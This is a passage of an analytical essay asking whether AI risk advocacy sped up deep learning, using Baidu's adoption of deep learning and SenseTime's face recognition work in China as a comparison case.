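# Chinese AI as a test of whether AI risk advocacy sped up deep learning

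## The claim about AI risk advocacy, and how China could test it

The AI risk movement is a loose network of writers, donors and researchers who have warned since about 2000 that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. Some of them also helped start three leading Western AI companies: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics, many of them inside the movement, suspect that the warnings therefore made advanced AI arrive sooner. Chinese companies offer a possible way to test this. Baidu, SenseTime, Alibaba and later DeepSeek built strong AI systems largely outside the movement, so their choices are evidence about how AI might have developed without the warnings.

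Most of the movement is made up of rationalists, who pursue self-improvement through rigorous reasoning, and effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. The central figure for both groups is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist. According to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 and the community blog LessWrong in 2009. He had started out wanting to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a syndicated New York Times profile from 2025, he changed his mind because he came to think that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so a system does not get kinder as it gets smarter, and that a powerful system pursuing almost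 any goal may adopt strategies that harm people.

When Yudkowsky began writing, these arguments concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. Deep learning made them urgent. A deep learning system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. To train the network, a programmer runs it on examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough of these changes, the network can recognise things that nobody wrote rules for. The idea was decades old by 2012, and most computer vision researchers had a low opinion of it.

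AlexNet changed their minds that autumn. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained this network of eight layers and about 60 million weights on two gaming graphics cards. They entered it in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories and get five guesses for each. AlexNet got 15.3% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever recalled that the group decided to try ImageNet after Krizhevsky wrote extremely fast code for training such networks on graphics chips. Worry about AI plays no part in his account. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, apply the same method to text, learning to predict what comes next.

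### The claim, step by step

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the claim bluntly on Twitter on 3 February 2023, writing that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023) reproduces the post, in which Altman argued that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and belongs to the movement, made the claim more generally: "the best AI capabilities companies got started by AI safety proponents". He compared the result to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties.

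The claim is that founders took up the movement's ideas, met funders through it, and started labs, that these labs trained very large models earlier than anyone else would have, and that rivals followed. Each step needs its own evidence, because if someone else would have taken it at about the same time anyway, the movement's part in it did not change when deep learning advanced.

There is fairly good evidence that founders of AI labs took up the advocates' ideas. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, as Alexander points out, and Altman was speaking about himself and his colleagues. Still, several of the published accounts rely on a single witness. The New York Times profile and *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025) both repeat Altman's statement crediting Yudkowsky for OpenAI's founding without adding an independent source. Altman also had a reason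 to needle Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that powerful AI systems would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met, so any influence he had on OpenAI came mostly through his writing.

Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis met the venture capitalist Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky, according to millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the episode from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Legg had taken Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering of people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. The New York Times profile says the introduction to Thiel took place in 2010 and calls him DeepMind's first major investor. Keach Hagey interviewed hundreds of people for *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, and places Thiel near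 the centre of the OpenAI story too. Washington Free Beacon's review of the book, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, describes Thiel as a mentor of both Altman and Yudkowsky. So a small number of people connected the movement to money, and Thiel knew the main figures on both sides.

The introduction may have brought DeepMind's funding forward by a couple of years at most. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was a contrarian bet, but by late 2012 he would invest no more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. If an AGI company looked mainstream to Thiel within two years, other backers would probably have been willing to invest soon. Those years could still have been important, because DeepMind had a team and a record by the time Google bought it in 2014, and a company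 started in 2013 might have turned out differently.

The other two labs were founded at least partly because of the first. Alexander notes that OpenAI's founders could hardly claim to be avoiding a race, since they probably started one by setting up a competitor to DeepMind. *Speedrun*, a podcast episode with Hagey and the journalist Karen Hao among its guests, traces the competition to a fear of "AI dictatorship" shared by Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, each of whom believed he could build the technology safely before someone worse did. Amodei left OpenAI with a group of safety researchers to found Anthropic. Alexander says that rationalists and effective altruists supplied most of an early $580 million funding round. Of the three labs, Anthropic is the hardest to imagine without the movement, but it is also the youngest, so its founding explains the least about how the race began.

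The argument depends most on the decision to build very large models early. The blogger henryaj, writing from inside effective altruism, argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that a small group of effective altruists worked out scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, its data or the computing power behind it grows. Because these formulas predicted the result of a training run, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one became an investment rather than a gamble. Amodei and Paul Christiano, another early effective altruist, also helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers train it to behave as a helpful assistant. They meant it as a safety technique, and it turned language models into products. According to Hao, whom henryaj quotes, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand Nvidia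 V100 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer to train a single language model, the future GPT-3, while many OpenAI researchers doubted that the idea would work and some wanted to scale up in smaller steps.

That doubt inside the company is evidence that early scaling was not inevitable. So is DeepMind's experience. According to the LessWrong review, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. But its founders had encountered the same ideas about AGI, in some cases earlier, so the ideas alone did not produce the bet on size. Nor did the effective altruists at OpenAI make that bet alone. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, directed the scaling of its language models, and he had learned in Hinton's Toronto laboratory what bigger networks could do. Without Amodei, Sutskever would still have been there, though he might have had fewer chips and a weaker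 argument for getting them.

The claim also extends to rivals. henryaj writes that American efforts "spurred on" the Chinese lab whose open model, by mid-2026, came close to one of Anthropic's best at a fraction of the price. A comment under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* had already made the connection in the months after ChatGPT's release. The commenter says that a week earlier, the Peking University professor Zhu Song-Chun had told a political conference that China must go all in to beat the United States to AGI, and that ChatGPT was the proof of concept that justified heavy spending. The order of events is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT influenced Zhu, or that Zhu influenced any spending.

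henryaj admits that nobody knows whether all of this would have happened anyway. Altman, for his part, has objected to the kind of story that his own post tells. When Hagey was writing his biography he complained of the "warping of history" that comes when people credit one person with a company or a technological revolution. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay that imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never talked to Hassabis, Altman or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a different objection. People who blame Yudkowsky or effective altruism for the race tend to assume that the companies would have cared about safety in any case. Take the movement away, and the early concern for safety at the leading firms may go too. This bears on whether the movement did more harm than good, which is a larger question than whether it changed the dates. Acceleration, in the sense that matters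 here, is only the number of months by which the movement brought a given level of AI forward. People who have argued about it have guessed at anything from a few months to more than a decade.

### What a comparison case has to be like

We can't observe how AI would have developed since 2000 without Yudkowsky. The usual remedy is to find a control, a similar case without the influence under study, which shows roughly what would have happened. To learn whether a drug works, for example, a doctor looks at similar patients who did not take it. China is the obvious candidate for the AI risk movement because it is the only country outside the United States with several companies near the frontier.

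China is a good control only if the people who made decisions in Chinese AI had little exposure to the movement. Exposure here means encountering the movement's ideas and acting on them, so it would include a founder who set out to build AGI because of something Bostrom wrote, but not an engineer who once read LessWrong and carried on as before.

The control must also be similar in other respects. If a Chinese company built a large model two years after OpenAI because it could not get enough chips, the delay is not evidence about Yudkowsky's influence. Differences in talent, capital, data and state demands could confuse the comparison in the same way. On similarity alone, some American companies are better controls. Alexander names Facebook and Salesforce as companies just behind the risk-linked labs (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and less concerned with safety. However, Facebook is a poor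 control because it was not isolated from those labs. Its researchers went to the same conferences as OpenAI's and could change employers without changing cities.

Comparing a treated case with a control is reliable only if the treatment doesn't spill over to the control. Statisticians call this condition "no interference", and it is easily violated. Suppose 20 in every 100 people in a village would catch flu over the winter if nobody were vaccinated. A doctor vaccinates half the village, and 4 in 100 of the vaccinated fall ill. The vaccinated pass on less flu, so only 10 in 100 of the unvaccinated fall ill. Comparing the two halves suggests that the doctor's campaign spared the vaccinated 6 cases per 100, when it actually spared them 16.

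Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a survey of marriage and descent customs in some 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute in London, and based his argument on which customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had arrived at their customs independently. If twenty of them had copied a rule from one neighbour, Tylor was counting one case twenty times. It is similarly unclear whether a Chinese lab that trains a large language model after reading how OpenAI did it has made a second discovery or copied the first.

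Exposure and interference are easy to confuse, and the difference is central to the Chinese case. The founder of a Chinese lab may never have heard of Yudkowsky but still start from OpenAI's published methods, hire people who trained in American labs, and raise money from investors excited by ChatGPT. Such a lab has no exposure but a great deal of interference, so showing that its founder had no interest in AI risk does not make the lab a control.

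A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let U be the date of the first American model at some level of ability, and C the date of the first Chinese one. Let U₀ and C₀ be the dates at which the two countries would have got there in a world without the AI risk movement, and assume that the United States would have been first in that world too. The acceleration is U₀ − U. Nobody can observe it. The lag between the countries, C − U, is observable, and the two are related like this:

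C − U = (U₀ − U) + (C₀ − U₀) − (C₀ − C)

The lag equals the acceleration, plus any head start America would have had without the movement, minus the time China gained from the movement's ideas or from what the risk-linked labs produced. The lag measures the acceleration only if the last two terms are zero or cancel out. To take invented figures, a lag of 6 months could come from an acceleration of 24 months, an American head start of 12 and a Chinese gain of 30. It could also come from an American head start of 6 months, with no acceleration and no Chinese gain. China's gain can also be negative, for instance if the movement helped to start a race that led American officials to withhold chips from China.

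The interference term is easy to overlook. In his blog post, Alexander asks whether we would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The years are made up, as he says of the first two. But the question treats China's date as fixed, as though Chinese labs would get there in 2048 even if American labs had not gone first and shown the way. henryaj describes Chinese labs as "spurred on" by American ones, which implies that if the American labs had slowed down, the Chinese labs would have been later too. These views lead to opposite conclusions about slowing down, and the Chinese record is one of the few sources of evidence for choosing between them.

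### Three questions for the Chinese record

"Would AI have arrived anyway?" is too broad a question to test against that record, because the evidence from China might support a yes to one part of it and a no to another.

One question is whether deep learning would have spread without help from people worried about AI. Few careful critics argue that it needed their help, and most versions of the acceleration claim concern what happened after deep learning had caught on. AlexNet came out of a university laboratory, its advantage was plain from a single number, and any company with photographs to sort or speech to transcribe had a reason to want it. If a Chinese firm took it up soon afterwards for ordinary business reasons, that would be good evidence that deep learning could spread without such help.

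It is harder to tell whether anyone would have built very large language models, because a company had to spend heavily before it could see the return. henryaj doubts that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on such training runs, or wanted to. The best evidence would be a Chinese company that discovered for itself how performance grows with scale, or committed serious computing power to a language model, before OpenAI showed what one could do. A large Chinese model built after that is weaker evidence, however good the model is.

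Another question is whether anyone would have aimed at AGI without the movement. Altman's remark about respectable opinion concerns this question. The movement's influence is easiest to believe here, because AGI was a strange ambition in 2010 and the movement was one of the few places where people took it seriously. A company can do excellent work on face recognition or search for a decade without aiming at AGI. A Chinese founder who set out to build AGI for reasons unrelated to fear of it, and who did not get the goal from DeepMind or OpenAI, would be evidence that someone would have aimed at it anyway. It is much harder to establish that a founder did not get the goal from those two companies than that fear was not the motive.

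China is a fairer test of the claim in some years than in others. In 2012, the risk-linked labs had almost no influence on Chinese research, because DeepMind had published almost nothing and OpenAI did not exist. But nobody had yet trained a large language model in today's sense, so the fairest years bear mainly on the spread of deep learning, and much less on the harder questions about large models and AGI. By the time Chinese labs were building very large models and talking openly of AGI, they could draw on many results from OpenAI. A single verdict on China would average over these differences, so the evidence has to be assessed period by period.

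## Baidu takes up deep learning, 2012 to 2016

Baidu runs China's dominant search engine and earns most of its money from the advertisements beside the results. It started building products with deep learning in 2012.

Baidu's deep learning work began with Kai Yu, who studied in Nanjing and took his doctorate in Munich. According to *Kai Yu's Home Page*, he ran a department at NEC Labs in northern California, working on image recognition and multimedia search, until he left for Baidu in April 2012. He was well placed to judge a new method of image recognition, because his NEC group had helped win the first ImageNet competition in 2010 with older methods, in which engineers decided by hand what features of a picture the program should look for.

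Yang and Yu's *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*, a notice for a demonstration at the NIPS machine learning conference, dates Baidu's deep learning work for its products from July 2012. The ImageNet organisers did not announce AlexNet's result until that autumn, so AlexNet can't have prompted Baidu to start. It may have sped up the work, because the earliest product with a firm date came afterwards. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), Baidu put deep learning into its voice search in November 2012, four months after Yu opened his lab in Beijing.

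An expert had good reasons to start working on deep learning in July 2012. On Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, Geoffrey Hinton recalled that his group had shown in 2009 that neural networks could beat the best existing technology at one part of speech recognition, and that the big speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google had switched to them by 2010. Google had also trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images from YouTube, which learned to pick out cats without anyone labelling them. Newspapers reported this in June 2012.

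### The auction for Hinton's company

Yu had met Hinton at a conference and noticed the AlexNet paper at once. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to join the company in Beijing. Hinton turned it down, but the size of the offer made him wonder what other companies would pay. He and his students set up a company, DNNresearch, solely to be bought, and auctioned it in December 2012 from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe.

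Hinton names Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and Baidu as the bidders, and so do Metz and colleagues, who had documents from the auction. DeepMind dropped out early. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Google and Baidu then outbid each other by $1 million at a time. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and sold to Google, although Baidu was still willing to bid. He had spent the summer working with Jeff Dean's group at Google and liked it. He also couldn't fly at the time, which ruled out going to China. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced the sale the following March without giving a price.

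Baidu made the offer that started the auction and was prepared to pay more than $40 million for three researchers who had just won an image-recognition contest. It lost as much for personal reasons as for commercial ones. DeepMind, the only bidder with links to the AI risk movement, had little effect on the price.

The auction may have affected DeepMind more than the reverse. According to Metz and colleagues, Demis Hassabis had always told his staff that the company would stay independent, but he decided to sell when he saw large companies buying up researchers. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million. If that account is right, Baidu's bidding was part of the pressure that led a lab linked to AI risk advocacy to sell to Google. The two countries' AI industries were already influencing each other in 2012.

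### The institute and Andrew Ng

Baidu turned Yu's lab into the Institute of Deep Learning in 2013. Huanqiu's *成立硅谷实验室 百度向谷歌"大脑"全面宣战*, a Chinese news report from May 2014, says that Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, ran the institute himself, while vice presidents ran the business divisions. The company had kept a two-person office in Silicon Valley since 2011, mainly to recruit. By May 2014 it had 28 people, including Xu Wei, formerly a senior scientist at Facebook, and Ren Wu, formerly a chief software architect at the chip company AMD. In January 2014 Baidu advertised for AI researchers under 30 anywhere in the world, at salaries starting at a million yuan.

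Business Insider's *Google's Big Chinese Competitor, Baidu, Is Setting Up Shop In Google's Backyard* (2013) reported that the institute's new Cupertino office was about six miles from Google's headquarters. Yong Liu, who worked for Baidu in Silicon Valley until January 2014, told MIT Technology Review that the 30 or so senior engineers and scientists he found there were all Chinese.

Andrew Ng's arrival in May 2014 changed that. Ng, a Stanford professor, had helped set up Google Brain, the project that produced the cat network. Yu was a friend and urged him to come. Baidu made him responsible for three labs, two of them in Beijing and a new one in Silicon Valley. The company planned to spend $300 million over five years on the Silicon Valley lab and a development office on the same floor, and Ng wanted 70 researchers and engineers in the lab by the end of 2015. (The figure is sometimes taken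 for Baidu's whole AI budget, but it covered only the California site.)

Ng told VentureBeat that Baidu was the best place "to advance the AI mission", because such research needs a lot of data and computing power and few companies could supply both. He also liked how quickly it made decisions. Adam Gibson, who co-founded a deep learning startup, said that an order for 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) arrived within 24 hours and would have taken weeks or months at Google. Ng said that Baidu had been the first company to build a GPU cluster for deep learning. Gibson was an outsider and Ng was talking about his new employer, so their remarks don't settle who was ahead, but both men describe Baidu buying hardware in bulk before Ng had settled in.

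### Why a search company could afford it

The November 2012 change cut voice search's recognition errors by a quarter. If the old system got 20 words in 100 wrong, the new one would get 15 wrong. A similar change cut errors in reading printed text from photographs by almost a third, which helped the translation app with things like restaurant menus. Image search could now recognise what a photograph showed and look for others like it, where simpler methods matched colours and patterns. Yu said in The Next Web's *How ‘China’s Google’ Baidu uses deep learning to make your phone smarter* (2014) that Baidu's image recognition did better than Google's in 68% of the cases it tested and worse in 14%. Baidu chose the cases and judged the results, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company was ahead.

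Voice and image search mattered more as people moved to phones, where speaking or taking a picture is often easier than typing. Baidu had been slow to adapt to phones, and a newer rival, So.com, had taken 16% of desktop searches by 2014, so better speech and image recognition was a way to keep users.

Advertising brought in money more directly. A search engine typically charges an advertiser only when somebody clicks, so the revenue it can expect from showing an advertisement is the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. Suppose a florist bids 10 yuan a click and a hotel bids 6, and that 2% of people who see the florist's advertisement would click on it, compared with 5% for the hotel's. Showing the florist's advertisement earns 0.20 yuan on average, and showing the hotel's earns 0.30. A search engine that ranks by bid alone, because it has no estimate of the click rates, shows the florist's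 and earns a third less. Neural networks are well suited to estimating click rates from millions of past clicks. In NVIDIA's *CUDA Spotlight*, Ren Wu listed click-rate estimation among the deep learning products that Baidu was already running in 2014, alongside visual search, speech and translation. He said that together they served billions of requests a day.

Robin Li told investors in April 2014 that deep learning had helped to raise profits and revenue in the first quarter, but he didn't say by how much. Baidu's growth doesn't show how much deep learning contributed, because the company was growing fast before the technology could have made much difference. Baidu (2013) reported revenue of 22.3 billion yuan ($3.58 billion) for 2012, up 53.8% from 2011, and operating profit of about half that revenue.

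Baidu's California plan came to $60 million a year, or 1.7% of its 2012 revenue. Even a 2% rise in advertising income from better predictions would more than cover that, and Baidu could measure the rise by comparing the new system with the old one on live searches. It could therefore justify the spending without any belief about the future of intelligence.

### Deep Speech

The best-known product of Ng's new lab was a speech recogniser. In older recognisers, an acoustic model turned sound into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, a pronunciation dictionary turned phonemes into words, and a language model picked the most likely sentence. The speech groups that adopted neural networks around 2010 had replaced only the acoustic model. *Deep Speech* (December 2014), by Awni Hannun and colleagues at Baidu, replaced both the acoustic model and the dictionary with a single network that turned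 sound into letters, but kept a language model to correct the spelling.

The network processed a recording as a series of very short slices, each described by its energy at different pitches. One of its five layers passed information both forwards and backwards along the recording, so the output for each slice could depend on the slices before and after it. For each slice, the network gave a probability to every letter, to a space and to a "blank" meaning no new letter.

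Training such a network is awkward because a transcript gives the words without saying which slice each letter belongs to. Deep Speech used a method called connectionist temporal classification, which Alex Graves and colleagues had invented in Europe in 2006. It counts every possible way of spreading the letters over the slices. For the word "at" and three slices, with a dash for the blank, there are five: aat, att, -at, a-t and at-. Merge repeated letters, delete the blanks, and each of them becomes "at". The probability of the word is the sum over these five paths, and the probability of each path is the product of its three slice probabilities:

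P(at) = P(aat) + P(att) + P(-at) + P(a-t) + P(at-)

Training changes the weights to make this sum larger. Nobody has to mark where one sound ends and the next begins, so developers can train on any recording that has a transcript, which makes it much easier to use more data.

Baidu collected about 5,000 hours of recordings of 9,600 people reading aloud, and added existing recordings of telephone calls. The team mixed in background noise, and played noise through some speakers' headphones to make them raise their voices as people do in a crowd. They split the training across several GPUs. On a standard test of telephone conversations, Baidu's system, Deep Speech, got 16.0% of the words wrong, a little better than the best published result on the full test. On the team's own noisy recordings it got 19.1% wrong, compared with 30.5% for Google's public speech service and 43.8% for Apple's. That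 comparison used only 82 noisy sentences, and Baidu had trained its system specifically for noise.

*Deep Speech 2*, which 34 authors published in December 2015, applied the same idea on a larger scale. The network had up to 11 layers, and the team trained it on 11,940 hours of English speech and 9,400 hours of Mandarin. They changed little for Mandarin except the output, which had about 6,000 characters instead of 26 letters. Older systems would have needed a new set of phonemes and a new dictionary.

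On 100 short Mandarin voice queries, the system got 3.7% of the characters wrong, and a committee of five Chinese speakers got 4.0% wrong. On clear English readings from the Wall Street Journal, it got 3.6% of the words wrong, and paid transcribers got 5.0% wrong. On English with real background noise, the system got 21.8% wrong and the transcribers 11.8%. Synced's *Interview with Andrew Ng* gives the system's accuracy as 97%, which is close to the result for short Mandarin queries but much too high for noisy English.

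Most of the engineering effort went into speed. The team wrote its own code for sharing work among up to 16 GPUs, which made training seven times as fast and cut experiments from weeks to days. The researchers could then try more ideas and see how adding data affected the results. Errors fell by about 40% each time the training set grew tenfold, a pattern Baidu's researchers studied properly in 2017.

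A full training run took tens of exaFLOPs, or tens of billions of billions of arithmetic operations. That is at most about one petaFLOP/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Five years later, GPT-3 took more than 3,000 times as much. Baidu could treat a run of this size as ordinary product development rather than a gamble.

### How far behind Baidu was

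Baidu's voice search came two to three years after the American groups switched to neural networks for speech recognition. The gap between products was much shorter, as Hinton says neural speech recognition reached Android phones in 2012, the same year as Baidu's. Google had an organised deep learning project in 2011, a year before Yu's lab opened. Facebook recruited Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, in late 2013, after Baidu had founded its institute.

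In translation, however, Baidu was probably ahead of Google. Baidu's language team told Synced that its online translator had used neural networks a year before Google's did, and Ng said the same. They were describing their own work, but Baidu published a paper on neural translation between several languages in 2015, and Google announced its neural translator in 2016.

In the equation for the lag between countries, these short gaps mostly measure the head start that American companies had for reasons unrelated to the movement. The movement had no visible part in the American advances that Baidu followed, so the acceleration and anything China gained from the movement are both close to zero here. The head start was between a few months and about two years in commercial speech and image recognition, and may have been negative in translation. It was short partly because papers and people crossed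 the Pacific freely, so it is a poor guide to the lag in a technology that companies keep secret or that needs chips China can't buy.

### How independent Baidu was

Almost everyone who led this work had spent years in American laboratories. Yu and Yuanqing Lin both came from NEC's lab in Cupertino. Lin later became head of Baidu Research, according to insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017). Ren Wu had worked at HP and AMD. Adam Coates, who ran the Silicon Valley lab, followed Ng from Stanford, where he had led a team that used Nvidia's off-the-shelf graphics chips to roughly match Google's cat network for $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost. Robin Li had been an engineer at Infoseek, a search company in Sunnyvale, before he co-founded Baidu. The Deep Speech team also worked in Sunnyvale, a few minutes from Google.

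Baidu's Beijing offices still contributed more than money. Before Ng arrived, Yu's team there had put deep learning into voice search, image search and advertising, and had trained networks on clusters of GPUs. Ng credited Yu with getting it into "an incredible number of products". But the methods came from Toronto, Stanford, Microsoft and elsewhere abroad, and the chips came from Nvidia. We therefore can't tell from Baidu's record when Chinese researchers would have developed deep learning if cut off from North America.

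Baidu's dependence on North American research weakens the test of the movement's influence less than it seems to. The comparison would be spoiled if the movement had motivated the researchers whose methods Baidu borrowed, but they were trying to lower error rates in speech and image recognition. Hinton told Mitchell that he did not fully appreciate the existential threat from AI until the beginning of 2023, and Ng publicly dismissed such fears. The reasons that Yu, Ng and Li gave at the time concerned users, revenue, data and competition with Google. People talking to investors and technology reporters would give such reasons whatever their motives, but Baidu's choice of products fits what they said.

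Baidu had a few connections to the risk-linked labs, but none early enough to explain why it took up deep learning. Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, joined Baidu two years after it had started. He worked on Deep Speech 2, which lists him first because the names are in alphabetical order. Graves had moved to DeepMind by 2014, when he and a Toronto colleague published a recogniser that went from sound to letters much as Deep Speech did later that year. DeepMind may therefore have saved Baidu some time, although the central method was eight years old and Ng's students at Stanford were also working on it. DeepMind's influence was easier to see after it released WaveNet, a network for generating speech, in September 2016. Baidu used a version of WaveNet in its own speech generator the next year.

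Commercial adoption of deep learning did not need the AI risk movement, though in China it did need North American research. I am highly confident of this for search, speech and advertising, where results came quickly and a company could measure them. Baidu's experience is much weaker evidence about AGI. Li told an audience in 2014 that the Baidu Brain project had about the intelligence of a child of two or three. Wu expected "true artificial intelligence" to emerge within a few years, but his example was real-time translation. Ng and Coates had the most ambitious research aim, software that could learn about the world without labelled examples, but the system that made their lab famous learned from thousands of hours of recordings that people had transcribed.

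## SenseTime, state demand and the shock of AlphaGo, 2014 to 2019

Baidu added deep learning to a business that already made money. The first Chinese companies founded to sell AI itself mostly sold face recognition. The best known, SenseTime, came out of Tang Xiao'ou's laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Tang had earned his doctorate at MIT and spent several years leading a computer vision group at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing.

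### Face recognition in Hong Kong

In 2014 researchers compared face recognition systems on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test made up of news photographs of public figures. The system decides whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person, so guessing gets about half right. People get 97.53% right when they see only the cropped face, and about 99.2% when they also see the hair and the background.

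In March 2014 Facebook announced DeepFace, a deep network it had trained on more than four million photographs of its users. DeepFace scored 97.35% on LFW, a face verification benchmark. A month later Tang's group passed both DeepFace and the human score for cropped faces. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) reports 98.52% for a statistical method that was not a deep network. The group's deep networks, called DeepID, soon scored higher.

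| System | Date | Correct | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, cropped faces | 2009 | 97.53% | 148 |
| DeepFace (Facebook) | March 2014 | 97.35% | 159 |
| GaussianFace (Hong Kong) | April 2014 | 98.52% | 89 |
| DeepID (Hong Kong) | June 2014 | 97.45% | 153 |
| DeepID2 (Hong Kong) | June 2014 | 99.15% | 51 |
| DeepID2+ (Hong Kong) | December 2014 | 99.52% | 29 |

The first DeepID was level with DeepFace, since its lead of six pairs is well within the margin of error. The figure for DeepID2+ comes from *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014), which first corrected a few pairs that the test's makers had mislabelled.

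Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, made the biggest improvement by training a network on two tasks at once. The network turns each photograph into a list of 160 numbers. One task is to work out from those numbers which of about 8,000 people the photograph shows, so the network has to give different people different numbers. The other task is to give similar numbers to different photographs of the same person, whatever the lighting or the angle. If d is the distance between two lists and m is a fixed margin, the penalty for a pair of photographs is:

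½d² if they show the same person

½(m − d)² if they show different people and d is less than m

Two photographs of different people get no penalty if their lists are further apart than the margin, m. If m is 10, two photographs of the same person at a distance of 4 get a penalty of 8, and photographs of two different people at that distance get a penalty of 18. Training lowers these penalties by moving lists for the same person closer together and lists for different people further apart. With this method, the group's error rate fell from 2.55% to 0.85%.

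The test was much easier than police work, because news photographs are well lit and their subjects often face the camera. But it roughly measures the lag between the countries, which was about zero in early 2014. Tang's group then led until Google scored 99.63% in March 2015. The group had trained its networks on about 200,000 celebrity photographs from the web, so it achieved these results without help from the police.

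Tang and several colleagues founded SenseTime in October 2014. Three young graduates of Tsinghua University had founded its main rival, Megvii, in Beijing in 2011. An early Megvii customer was Alibaba's payment service Alipay, which used face recognition to check people's identities. SenseTime, Megvii and a third company, Yitu, were thriving years before the ministries had an AI policy to support them, according to The China Project's *China's AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration*.

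### ResNet and Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Sun Jian became Megvii's chief scientist in 2016. Shortly before, at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, he had worked with two doctoral students and Kaiming He, who had earned his doctorate in Tang's laboratory, to invent one of the most widely used techniques in deep learning.

They were working on a puzzle about depth. A network with more layers ought to be at least as good as one with fewer, because the extra layers could simply pass on their input unchanged. In practice, adding layers beyond a certain depth made networks worse, even on the pictures they had trained on, because training did not find that simple solution. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, got round this by adding the input of each small group of layers to the group's output. If the input is x and the layers compute F(x),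 the group passes on:

H(x) = F(x) + x

Engineers call the path that carries x forward a residual connection, or skip connection. With it, the layers have to learn only the change to x. If the best output for an input of 5 is 5.1, they have to produce 0.1, and if no change would help, 0, which is easy to learn.

The team's network, ResNet, had up to 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Several of these networks combined won the 2015 ImageNet competition, getting 3.57% of the test pictures wrong, compared with AlexNet's 15.3% three years earlier. Tse and Wang report in Sydney Business Insights that all the top teams in the competition were Chinese for two years running, and that half of them were based in China.

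Almost every large network since then has used residual connections, including the language models behind ChatGPT, so ideas were also moving from China to the United States. American labs probably would have had a similar method soon without ResNet, because a Swiss group had published a network with similar shortcuts seven months earlier. It is also debatable how Chinese ResNet was, because the researchers were Chinese and worked in Beijing but an American company paid them.

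### What police contracts did for the industry

Police forces became important customers for face recognition, and they could offer companies data as well as money. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images of faces. A company that works on such a system can use the images to improve its software, then sell that software to shops.

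Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to measure how much the data helped. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies working on face recognition, matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counted the software products each company registered with the industry ministry. Because stronger companies win more contracts, the economists compared companies that had won police contracts only with each other. They compared those whose first contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per person with those whose first contract came from an area with few. Both groups had gained a police customer, but the first had access to more video.

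Over the next three years, companies with the data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2% over their level before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.9 products for the commercial figure. The companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, but the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, and the result hardly changed when the economists adjusted for age and capital. The data therefore probably caused at least part of the increase.

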